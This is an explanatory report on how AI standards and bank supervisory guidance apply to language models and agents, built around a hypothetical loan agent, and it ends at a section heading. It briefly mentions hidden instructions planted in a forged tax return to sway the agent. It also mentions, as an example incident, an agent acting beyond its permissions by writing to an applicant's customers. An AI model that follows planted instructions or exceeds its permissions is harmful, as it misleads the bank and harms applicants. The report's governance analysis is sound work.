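# Governance guidance for large language models and AI agents: what is still unsettled about bias, explainability and accountability

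## What does AI governance guidance ask for, and why do language models and agents fit it badly?

AI governance guidance is official advice on how organisations should choose, test, document and supervise the artificial intelligence they use. Much of this advice is the same whoever writes it. An organisation should know what a system is for, check the data behind it, test it before use, monitor it afterwards, keep records and name the people responsible. The European Commission's request for technical standards on AI covered ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and assessment of whether a system conforms to the rules.

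Most of this advice was developed for predictive models, which take a fixed set of facts about a person or thing and return a number. Organisations now also use language models and agents, which the advice fits badly. A language model learns from large amounts of text, produces text in reply to text, and has many possible uses that its maker did not specify. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can carry out a task over many steps and change things outside the conversation.

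### Law, guidance and standards

A law binds everyone it covers, and an authority or a court can punish a breach, but guidance is not binding by itself. Five US financial regulators explained the difference in the *Interagency Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2018), published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They do not take enforcement action on the basis of guidance, and their examiners do not criticise a bank for "violating" it. The Federal Reserve Board has since bound itself to that position in a regulation, *§ 262.7 Use of supervisory guidance* (2021).

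Guidance still matters because the supervisor that writes it also conducts the examinations. An examiner who finds an unsafe practice may cite the guidance as an example of a safe one. The main text of the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that non-compliance will not bring supervisory criticism, but a footnote adds that supervisors may act against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Ignoring the guidance is therefore riskier for a bank whose models are unsound.

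*Consumers and Standards*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a standard as a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, established by expert consensus and approved by a recognised body. Following a standard is voluntary by default, but Standards New Zealand's *Regulations and standards* lists the usual ways one can gain legal weight. Parliament can make it compulsory. A regulator can accept it as one of several ways to comply with a law. A government agency or private buyer can write it into a supplier's contract, which makes ignoring it a breach. A company in court can also cite its compliance as proof that it took all reasonable steps.

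The European Union has built a system on the second of those routes. Under the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies. Expert committees draft the text, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An annex maps the clauses to the legal provisions they support. National standards bodies vote on the draft, and the Commission checks the result against the Act. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, which makes it a harmonised standard. As Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, the standard's legal effect comes from this citation, not from its text.

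The citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat a product that follows the standard as meeting the matching legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. Under the Act's Article 40 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*), the presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so a standard on quality management creates no presumption about human oversight. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that one such standard, EN 18286:2026, took effect on 14 October 2026. The other standards the Commission asked for were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date.

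A company may prove compliance without applying the harmonised standards, but Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, doubt that many will, because the alternatives cost more and take longer. High-risk systems carry most of the Act's duties, and providers of certain high-risk systems have a further incentive to apply the standards, because doing so lets them assess themselves instead of using an outside assessor. Gornet and Maxwell also object that the Act uses a system designed for product safety to protect fundamental rights. They hold that no technical standard can certify that an AI system respects people's rights, because that depends on context and, in the end, on a judge. If they are right, a bank could comply fully with a standard and still lose a discrimination case.

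### Governing a credit score

The kind of system that all this suits best is an old one. A credit score, as section 1254.2 of the US housing finance regulations defines it, is a number or category that comes out of a statistical tool and serves to predict credit behaviour, including default. The US rules against discrimination in lending set conditions for calling a scoring system statistically sound, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022). The system evaluates applicants mechanically, from key attributes. Its developers must have:

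- based it on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period;
- built it for the purpose of evaluating creditworthiness;
- validated it by accepted statistical methods.

Someone must also revalidate it periodically and adjust it when its predictions slip.

Almost everything about such a model makes it easier to check. It has one job, takes in the same fields every time, such as income, debts and missed payments, and produces a single number. The same file always gives the same number. Most importantly, the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repaid, so it can measure how accurate the scores were. If it lends to 1,000 people whose scores imply a 4 per cent chance of default, about 40 should default. If 80 do, either conditions have changed or the model was wrong to begin with.

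Banks test, approve, monitor and document the quantitative models they rely on, a practice called model risk management. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, development starts with a clear statement of purpose, and testing may include data from outside the developers' sample and time period. Independent reviewers then validate the model, generally before anyone uses it, by checking that it is sound and works for its intended use. They examine its design and assumptions, compare its outputs with actual outcomes ("outcomes analysis"), and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. They need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to force changes. The bank also keeps an inventory of its models and must try to understand the ones it buys, even when the vendor withholds the code.

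A score can still be wrong, and when the bank turns an applicant down, it never finds out whether that was a mistake, because there is no loan to repay. But for the loans it does make, it can compare the prediction with whether the borrower repaid.

### A bank's loan agent

Now suppose the bank gives its loan applications to an agent. A self-employed carpenter applies for a loan to buy a van. The agent reads the application, finds that last year's tax return is missing, and writes to ask for it. When the return arrives, the agent orders a credit report, assesses the documents, recommends approving or declining the loan, and writes the letter to the carpenter. A loan officer may read the recommendation before the letter goes out, depending on the bank's process.

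Several organisations may be involved in producing that letter, and the AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of its work. The company that trained the language model is a provider. A software firm that builds the loan agent on that model and sells it is also a provider (the Act's term is "downstream provider"), and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds the agent itself and runs it under its own name, it is both provider and deployer.

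### Where the agent departs from the score

The agent's output is open-ended text. The Federal Reserve's guidance defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and a letter to a carpenter is not a quantitative estimate. The same guidance expressly excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope. Somebody has to read the letter to judge whether it is accurate, complete and lawful, and two careful readers may disagree. The US lending rules call any method that is not a statistically sound scoring system a "judgmental system". On a plain reading, the agent's recommendation would fall into that category, so the validation criteria for scores would not apply to it.

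A system's purpose is also harder to define. The AI Act ties intended purpose to the specific context and conditions of use that the provider has in mind. It also defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. The model inside the loan agent may also draft marketing copy and debug software elsewhere in the same bank. The bank can write a narrow purpose for the agent, but it cannot assume that the company behind the model tested the model on carpenters' tax returns.

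A language model may also produce two different answers when given the same file twice. Engineers can suppress this variation by fixing the random seed and the hardware and software versions, but Bisconti and Galisai observe that live systems often do not match those conditions, because loads shift and updates are frequent. They propose that measured properties should stay stable when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way, rather than that outputs should be identical. For the bank, this could mean running one application fifty times and recording how often the recommendation changes. Someone would still have to decide how many changes are too many, and the carpenter's own decision would still rest on a single run.

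An outside provider can also change the model after the bank has validated it. If the bank validates its agent in March and the provider replaces the underlying model in May, the March results describe a system that the bank no longer runs. Vendors revise credit scores too, so the difference is partly one of pace, which matters when a full evaluation is expensive. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to separate what an organisation can monitor continuously from what it needs to test periodically and from the changes that call for a formal reassessment. The AI Act's term for the most serious changes is "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A bank may find it hard to tell whether a model update meets that test if it learns only that a new version has arrived.

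The agent's work also has no single outcome to check. Repayment still tests the recommendations to approve, but it doesn't show whether the request for the tax return was necessary, whether the agent read the return correctly, or whether the letter gave the real reason for a refusal. An applicant who gives up after a third request for documents never appears in the default statistics. Bisconti and Galisai argue more generally that bias and manipulation depend on context, and that testers need families of scenarios to detect them because no single score can. An independent laboratory must then be able to run the same scenarios and get similar results, which is much harder than recounting defaults.

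The last difference is specific to agents. A credit score has no effect until a person or another program uses it, whereas the agent takes actions itself. By the time a loan officer opens the file, it may have ordered the credit report and written to the applicant twice. If it sends its own letters, the carpenter may already have read the refusal and given up the van. For such systems, Bisconti and Galisai call for logs that record which tools the system used, with what settings and what results, so that people can diagnose and contain failures. These logs are useful for that, but they can't reverse an action the agent has already taken, such as sending a letter.

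Banks have dealt with most of these problems before in loan officers, who also write letters, have good and bad days, and do many kinds of work that no single number captures. Banks manage officers through training, limits on authority and reviews of their files, and some of those controls carry over to the agent. But an officer's bad habit affects only her own files, while a fault in the agent can affect every application the bank receives. A bank can also ask an officer why she declined the carpenter with some hope that her answer reflects her actual reasons, and it has less basis for that hope with the agent.

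### Three questions

For the carpenter, and for the bank, the difficulties come down to three questions.

Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats people or groups that is unwanted under a stated norm. Whether an agent is fair therefore depends on the norm, which needs to be stated each time. For example, an agent could meet a norm of equal approval rates across groups but fail a norm of equal treatment for two files that differ only in the applicant's name, or the reverse.

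Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for an output in a form that a particular audience can use. A carpenter, for example, needs a different form from an auditor. A language model readily gives reasons when asked, but it is harder to get a faithful explanation, which reports what actually produced the output, than one that merely sounds plausible.

Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop a system. Accountability means having to answer for an outcome, give reasons for it and bear the consequences. With a credit score, the bank usually both oversees the system and answers for its outcomes. With the loan agent, the officer meant to check the letter may see it too late, the bank may not know that the model has changed, and the company that changed it knows nothing about the carpenter.

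## Which bodies write the standards, and what have they covered so far?

A bank that wants help with those questions can turn to dozens of documents from organisations that work in different ways. Countries vote in the formal international and European committees, while individual volunteers vote in an engineers' association. A US government institute asks for comments and then publishes what its staff have written. Software foundations leave most technical decisions to the people who maintain the code, and some governments have written their own frameworks. How a document is produced affects how much weight it carries and, to a fair degree, what it covers.

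### International committees

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, known as SC 42, is the main international committee on AI. It is a subcommittee of the joint technical committee that ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. According to ISO, SC 42 was founded in 2017 and its secretariat is the American National Standards Institute, a private body that represents the United States. Any country's standards body can choose to participate, and each participating country has one vote.

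Working groups of experts draft the standards. In November 2024 the leaders of the five main groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). National bodies vote first on whether to take up a project and later on the full draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. One country can't block the rest. In October 2024 the committee supported giving a taxonomy of AI methods nine more months, until April 2027, although the United Kingdom objected (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

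When a subject is still developing, the committee can instead publish a technical specification (TS), which needs less agreement than a full International Standard, or a technical report (TR), which only provides information. SC 42's documents on bias and explainability are both technical specifications. The committee agreed to ballot the bias project in October 2021 and published the specification in 2024. The explainability specification took from October 2020 to 2025. A guide to human oversight, which the committee agreed to ballot in April 2023, was still a draft in July 2026.

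Countries have reason to want to lead the drafting of standards, because the first version shapes the debate that follows. China leads the drafting of 78 international AI standards, according to a November 2026 headline on the Chinese news site 南方网, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域* (2026). SC 42's whole programme had 92 documents in July 2026, 44 published and 48 in preparation, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards portal. China's 78 therefore almost certainly include work in other committees.

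Agents hardly appear in SC 42's programme. The Luxembourg sheet names thirteen of the committee's open projects or series. Three concern generated content or language: the quality of generative AI's output, the risks of generative AI, and ways of evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems. No title mentions agents, but the sheet is only a selection and may omit a project on them. Agents were also missing from the main outcomes of the SC 42 parent committee's meeting in São Paulo in May 2026. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists groups on the metaverse and on neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain). It also lists a survey on future work, open from June to August, in which national bodies could have proposed agents as a topic.

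The closest thing ISO has to an agent standard is a proposal from a different committee, the one for distributed ledgers, the technology behind blockchains. The proposal, number 26983, is for a "governance framework for managing agent trustworthiness" and was out to ballot in August 2026. The list of new proposals from ISO (2026) puts it on a 36-month track, so even if the ballot succeeds, the standard would not be ready until about 2029. It is unclear from the title what kind of agent the proposal covers, and a ledger committee would be an unusual committee to write general rules for AI agents.

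The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, has begun to address agents more directly. Davison (2026), in *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity*, reported that in July ITU launched a focus group on trust and identity for humans and agents. ITU scheduled the group's first meeting for 30 November and 1 December 2026 in Paris, with chairs from the technology companies Thales and Cognizant. The group can write technical reports and specifications, but a parent committee on security would have to take these up before they could become ITU Recommendations, the agency's name for its standards.

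### European committees

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, share a committee on AI called JTC 21. National standards bodies vote here too, but their votes are weighted by country size. Once they approve a European Standard (EN), every member must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. ISO members do not have to do either for an ISO standard.

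JTC 21's remit is to support EU law, and it may adopt international standards where they suit that purpose. By July 2026 it had published 18 documents and had 35 in preparation, according to Portail Qualité. The standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and data quality were still drafts. A planned guide, TR 18347, will help companies understand how the standards fit together, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* states that the guide will contain no requirements and lead to no presumption of conformity.

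None of the seventeen JTC 21 drafts on the Luxembourg sheet has generative AI or agents in its title. The drafts on bias and oversight are still meant to cover the loan agent, because the AI Act treats systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, whether they are scorecards or agents. It is still unclear whether drafts written for all high-risk systems will give the bank any specific guidance on one that writes letters.

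ETSI, the third European standards body, began in telecommunications. Companies are direct members and do much of the drafting, but national bodies cast the final vote on a European Standard. ETSI's main AI document, EN 304 223, sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. The standard would help the bank protect the loan agent from someone who hides instructions in a forged tax return, but it does not test whether the agent treats applicants fairly.

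### Engineers and open-source foundations

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose standards work is open to people and companies without going through a government or national body. A group of volunteers votes on each draft, which passes only if at least 75 per cent of the group respond and at least 75 per cent of those who vote approve. This openness let the IEEE cover some subjects early. It has had a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems since 2021 (IEEE 7001) and one on algorithmic bias since 2024 (IEEE 7003). Neither gives a presumption of conformity in Europe. The bias standard sets out a process for an organisation to identify who may be affected, examine its data and document its choices, but does not set a score that a system must reach.

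Companies have also begun writing standards for agents themselves, rather than waiting for a committee. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to give developers a common way to connect language models to tools. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that two programs exchange. For example, a credit bureau that wants to sell reports to agents runs a server that lists its tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The bank's software gives this list to the language model. When the model requests the carpenter's report, the software sends the request to the bureau in the agreed form and passes the result back. Any agent that follows the protocol can use any server that does, so the bank can switch bureaus without rebuilding the connection.

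The protocol began as one company's specification, not a standard in ISO's sense. It came somewhat closer to being one in December 2025, when the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, announced the Agentic AI Foundation. According to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026), the new foundation's founding projects were the protocol, the payments company Block's agent software goose, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents. The foundation reported 305 member organisations in October 2026, up from 247 in August. Gold membership costs up to $220,000, and the Royal Bank of Canada is one of the new Gold members.

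Paying members sit on a board that handles budgets and admits projects, while each project's maintainers decide its technical content. No regulator requires anyone to use these protocols, but a tool vendor that ignores a widely used one loses customers. This reliance on adoption makes the protocols quick to change and hard to avoid, but it also limits what they cover. Developers adopt a protocol to make their systems work together, and they have much less reason to agree on a format for showing that an agent was justified in ordering a credit report.

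### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, has no power to regulate banks or AI companies. Its staff write voluntary guidance after public consultation, without a vote, but that guidance has wide influence. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that many organisations build their AI governance on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and that NIST's work often becomes part of procurement terms and supervisors' expectations. Pillsbury sells advice on AI governance, so it has an interest in saying this, but banks have seen the same happen with NIST's cybersecurity framework.

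NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The US administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for all AI since autumn 2026, whether or not it has superhuman ability.

The initiative has three pillars, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out:

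- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps, writes voluntary guidelines and works to keep the United States in the lead on agents in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** NIST looks for obstacles that stop agents from working together, while the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects.
- **Research.** NIST studies how to authenticate and identify agents, and develops security evaluations.

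NIST's launch announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, argues that agents are useful only if they can reach outside systems and internal data, and that people will not allow this unless the agents are reliable and work together. It treats slow or fragmented adoption as the problem to solve. It does not discuss the separate problem of agents unfairly treating the people they make decisions about.

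NIST began by taking comments on agent security until 9 March and on a paper about agent identity and authorisation until 2 April. It also planned listening sessions with the finance, health and education sectors from April. According to Pillsbury's summary, NIST's request on security asked for comments on human supervision, escalation and accountability structures. Pillsbury does not list bias or explanations among the topics.

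NIST's publications on agents since then have stayed on the same subject. Two posts on its cybersecurity blog, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October, deal with how a system can identify which agent is acting and on whose authority. The most substantial publication is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the centre wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA). Its ten voluntary practices include technical controls, monitoring, shutting an agent down, preserving evidence and notifying the government. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them.

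None of the ten practices is about bias or explanation, and the definition of an incident shows why. An incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If the loan agent wrote to the carpenter's customers without permission to ask about his income, that could be an incident. If it stayed within its permissions but recommended refusal more often for applicants with foreign names, it would not have compromised any control unless the bank had already turned its fairness policy into a control.

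NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists explainability and the management of harmful bias among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and a 2024 companion on generative AI includes harmful bias among twelve risks. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026) still features the framework prominently, along with a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure. The bank can therefore find separate NIST guidance on bias and on agents, but it will have to combine the two itself.

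### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates media and promotes the digital economy, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework offers guidance to organisations in any sector and follows earlier Singaporean frameworks for AI in general and for generative AI. The authority didn't need other countries to agree on the text, so it could address agents while the formal bodies were still finishing texts on older systems.

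The framework has four parts, and each applies fairly easily to the loan agent. In the first, the bank assesses the risks and sets limits on the agent in advance. It might let the agent read applications and order reports from one credit bureau, but give it no means of changing a customer's account. In the second, which keeps people accountable, the bank divides responsibilities among its own teams and its suppliers and decides which actions a person must approve, especially those that are hard to reverse. Sending a letter of refusal would be an obvious action to require approval for.

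The third part is technical controls. Before release, the bank tests whether the agent completes whole tasks, follows policy and uses its tools correctly, because the final answer can look sensible even when an earlier step was wrong. It then releases the agent gradually and monitors it. The last part concerns users. Applicants should know that they are dealing with an agent and whom to contact if something goes wrong, and loan officers need training to keep up their own skills.

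This framework addresses the bank's problem more closely than anything from SC 42 or JTC 21, but it is deliberately general. It covers the possibility that agents act in biased or unfair ways, but doesn't specify a measure of unfairness, a number of test runs or a pass mark. Two banks could follow it carefully and still produce tests that can't be compared.

### The main documents

The table shows the position in late 2026. Its entries for SC 42 and JTC 21 documents come from the Luxembourg sheet of July 2026, with one update: EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard in October.

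| Body | Document | Status | Subject | Text generation or agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | ISO/IEC 22989 | Published 2022 | Terms and concepts | Defines "AI agent" in an older, broader sense |
| SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | Management system | Any AI; no specific method |
| SC 42 | ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Published 2024 | Treating unwanted bias | No: classification and regression |
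| SC 42 | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published 2025 | Explainability | General |
| SC 42 | ISO/IEC 23282 | Draft | Evaluating language processing | Text, for accuracy |
| SC 42 | ISO/IEC 25590 | Draft | Output quality of generative AI | Text generation |
| SC 42 | ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Draft | Risks of generative AI | Text generation |
| SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42105 | Draft | Human oversight | General |
| ISO ledger committee | ISO/NP 26983 | Proposal | Trustworthiness of agents | Agents, of a kind not specified |
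| JTC 21 | EN 18286 | Harmonised, October 2026 | Quality management | Any high-risk system |
| JTC 21 | prEN 18283 | Draft | Managing bias | General |
| JTC 21 | prEN 18229-3 | Draft | Human oversight | General |
| ETSI | EN 304 223 | Published | Cybersecurity | General |
| IEEE | IEEE 7003 | Published | Algorithmic bias | General |
| NIST | AI Risk Management Framework | Published 2023; generative AI profile 2024 | Risk management | Text generation, in the profile |
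| NIST, NSA and CISA | Key practices on incidents | Published October 2026 | Agents that exceed their instructions | Agents |
| ITU | Focus group on trust and identity | No standard yet | Identity and trust | Agents |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Model Context Protocol | In use | Connecting models to tools | Agents |
| Singapore | Framework for agentic AI | Published January 2026 | Governance | Agents |

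### Terms, processes, measurement and interfaces

These standards fall into four types. Terminology standards define terms, so that a bank and its supplier mean the same thing by "robustness". Process standards set out what an organisation should do and record, such as assessing risks before release and reviewing them afterwards. Measurement standards specify how to obtain a result that someone else could reproduce. Interface standards define the format of messages between systems.

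Many documents cover process, including the standards on management systems, quality management, risk management and impact assessment, Singapore's framework, and most of NIST's guidance. Process standards suit committees because one text can apply to both a hospital and a bank, and it stays valid when the technology changes. This generality also makes them incomplete, because a process standard can require the bank to test the loan agent for errors without specifying how.

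There are also many interface standards, mostly from industry, and more are coming for payments and purchases. *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), written by Andrew Shikiar for the World Economic Forum, argues that commerce through agents needs an open way to verify that a person authorised a transaction and within what limits. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards of this sort as well as standards for logging in without passwords, so he is hardly neutral, but the need is real. A proof of authorisation would show that the bank allowed its agent to order a credit report, but measurement would still be needed to establish whether the agent read the report correctly.

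The Luxembourg sheet lists sixteen published documents or series from SC 42 and JTC 21. Judging by their titles and subjects, only two have much to do with measurement: a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks and, in part, a series on data quality. Neither covers measuring what a system writes or does. The rest define terms, survey a subject, or prescribe processes and competences.

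Even a simple measure, such as how often the bank's agent misreads a tax return, requires a definition of a misreading. It might be a wrong digit, an overlooked page, or a correct figure that the agent then describes misleadingly in its letter. The test also needs a set of returns that resembles those of real applicants, including the untidy ones, a fixed number of runs on each return, since the agent's answers vary, and a way to report how uncertain the result is. Writing all this down would make a supplier's claim of 2 per cent comparable with the bank's own finding of 5 per cent, since the two figures might otherwise differ only because the tests did.

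Some of this work is under way. SC 42's drafts include a series on testing AI and the document on evaluating language processing, and a revised text on performance measurement will cover classification and recommendation. The bank could apply the revised text to the agent's decisions to approve or decline, which are classifications, but not to its letters or requests for documents. In July 2026 NIST also opened an evaluation platform. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that it uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. These grades could help the bank choose a model, but they would not measure the agent the bank builds from it, which has its own instructions, tools and applicants.

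There is a case for leaving some of these gaps open for now. A committee that fixes a measure too early may lock in a poor one, and suppliers will then optimise their systems for it. A technical specification reduces that risk because a committee can revise or withdraw it more easily than a full standard. SC 42 has already published technical specifications on bias and explainability, but none for measuring either in a system that writes text and takes actions.

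## How do bank supervisors treat systems that their main guidance leaves out?

Besides the standards committees, banks can get advice from their supervisors, who examine them regularly and have long published guidance on how to manage models. In the United States, however, the main guidance has excluded generative and agentic AI since April 2026. It still covers the bank's credit score but no longer covers the loan agent.

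### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk in April 2011 in response to the 2008 financial crisis. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion essay in American Banker, banks had relied on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress, and too few independent people had challenged those models.

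The 2011 guidance said that a model could cause harm if it was wrong, or if it was sound but a bank used it for an unsuitable purpose. To prevent both, the guidance asked banks for sound development, independent validation, monitoring and governance, which is much the same work they do on a credit score today. It also asked them to review each model at least once a year and to have internal audit check that the whole process worked.

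The guidance called the validators' criticism "effective challenge". Suppose a validator finds that the data behind the bank's credit score include very few self-employed borrowers. She should be able to stop the bank from using the score on them until the developers fix the problem, even if the head of lending wants to use it sooner.

The 2011 guidance also defined a model by its quantitative output, so the loan agent would have fit that definition poorly too. Some banks applied the guidance to language models anyway. The American Banker essay mostly criticizes the agencies, but it concedes that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment.

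### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 text. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, attributes it to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The new guidance still covers development, validation, monitoring and governance, but its scope is narrower. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed-rule software that is not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

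The new guidance is more flexible for the models it still covers. According to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the rigour of validation should match a model's complexity and importance. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if other controls are in place.

Bank supervisors' main guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion applies whatever the bank uses the technology for. If a bank replaced its credit-scoring model with a language model, the new system would fall outside the guidance even though it informed the same lending decisions. If an AI agent consults the credit score and then writes its own recommendation, the guidance covers only the score.

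The OCC's April bulletin lists no practices for the excluded systems, but banks' general duties still require them to control the risks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC expects banks to run all their activities safely, soundly and lawfully, whether the technology is traditional or new. The laws against discrimination in lending apply when a bank uses an AI agent, as does the duty to give refused borrowers reasons. The OCC did not include the agencies' 2023 guidance on managing suppliers among the documents it withdrew in April, so banks still have advice on dealing with the model's supplier.

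The agencies promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". It is unclear whether they have done so. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) include no such request between 24 April and 2 June, and Newsroom America's account of the OCC's work on AI in November does not mention one.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework* (Bulletin 2026-54) to help its examiners assess how banks use AI in ordinary business, including credit decisions. According to a footnote, the April principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is more relevant to generative and agentic systems. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

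The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Human controls and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The questions in the last column are examples for the loan agent and do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | Components | A question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May the agent order a second credit report without asking anyone? |
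| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What would happen to applicants if the agent misread tax returns for a month? |
| Control | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Could hidden text in a tax return change the recommendation? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive is responsible for the agent, and what reports does she get? |
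| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Could staff handle the applications if the bank switched the agent off? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Did anyone test the agent again after the provider updated the model? |

The table includes model risk management even though the April guidance excludes these systems. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some model risk management principles may be instructive for AI. A bank may adapt how often it validates a system, how much it checks and how independent the validators are. These choices depend on the possible consequences, how fast the system changes, how much its answers vary and how far it relies on an outside provider. An examiner can therefore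 ask who validated the loan agent, but the bank has no official text that describes an adequate validation.

The OCC states that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks and that banks need not use it to assess themselves. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank does not have to define a separate risk appetite for AI, meaning a statement of how much of that risk it is willing to take. Morrison Foerster points out that the framework still offers insight into what examiners may consider. Large banks therefore seem unlikely to ignore it. As with other guidance, though, an examiner who objects to a bank's departure from the framework would need to identify an unsafe practice or a violation of law.

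### Which risk tier would the loan agent fall into?

In the framework, the OCC suggests an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers based on the potential consequences of failure, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight. Transfer of agency means how far the bank lets the system decide and act in place of a person. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The April guidance might not count the simple agent as a model.

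The loan agent's errors have serious consequences however the bank sets it up. A wrong refusal could leave the carpenter without his van and the work that depends on it. The same error across thousands of applications could expose the bank to bad loans or a discrimination case. Most of the other factors in Morrison Foerster's summary also point to a high tier, because the agent handles sensitive data, relies on an outside model, and gives reasons that the bank cannot easily verify.

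How much agency the bank transfers depends on what it allows the agent to do. If the agent only summarises the application and drafts a letter, and a loan officer makes the decision and sends the letter, the bank has transferred little. If the agent also orders credit reports and asks applicants for documents, it acts before anyone has checked its work, even if an officer still approves every refusal. If the agent makes the decision and sends the letter itself, it would belong in the highest tier on any sensible reading of these criteria.

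The agent could move to a higher tier without a change to the underlying model, because a manager let it send its own letters during a busy month. Morrison Foerster's summary suggests that a bank assess a system before deployment and again after material changes. The bank would be wise to count new permissions as material changes and to make someone responsible for approving them.

A higher tier could bring tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and stronger plans for handling failures. The bank might cap the number of documents the loan agent can request, require an officer to approve every refusal, and have a separate team test the agent before release.

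Banks may use human oversight to claim a lower tier than they should. An officer who approves 300 letters a day formally counts as a control, but she may not read any of them closely. The framework distinguishes approval before an action from monitoring during it, and monitoring requires a practical ability to intervene, so an examiner has grounds to ask what the officer can do in practice. However, the method is only illustrative, so two banks could put the same agent in different tiers without violating any requirement.

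### State examiners and routine examinations

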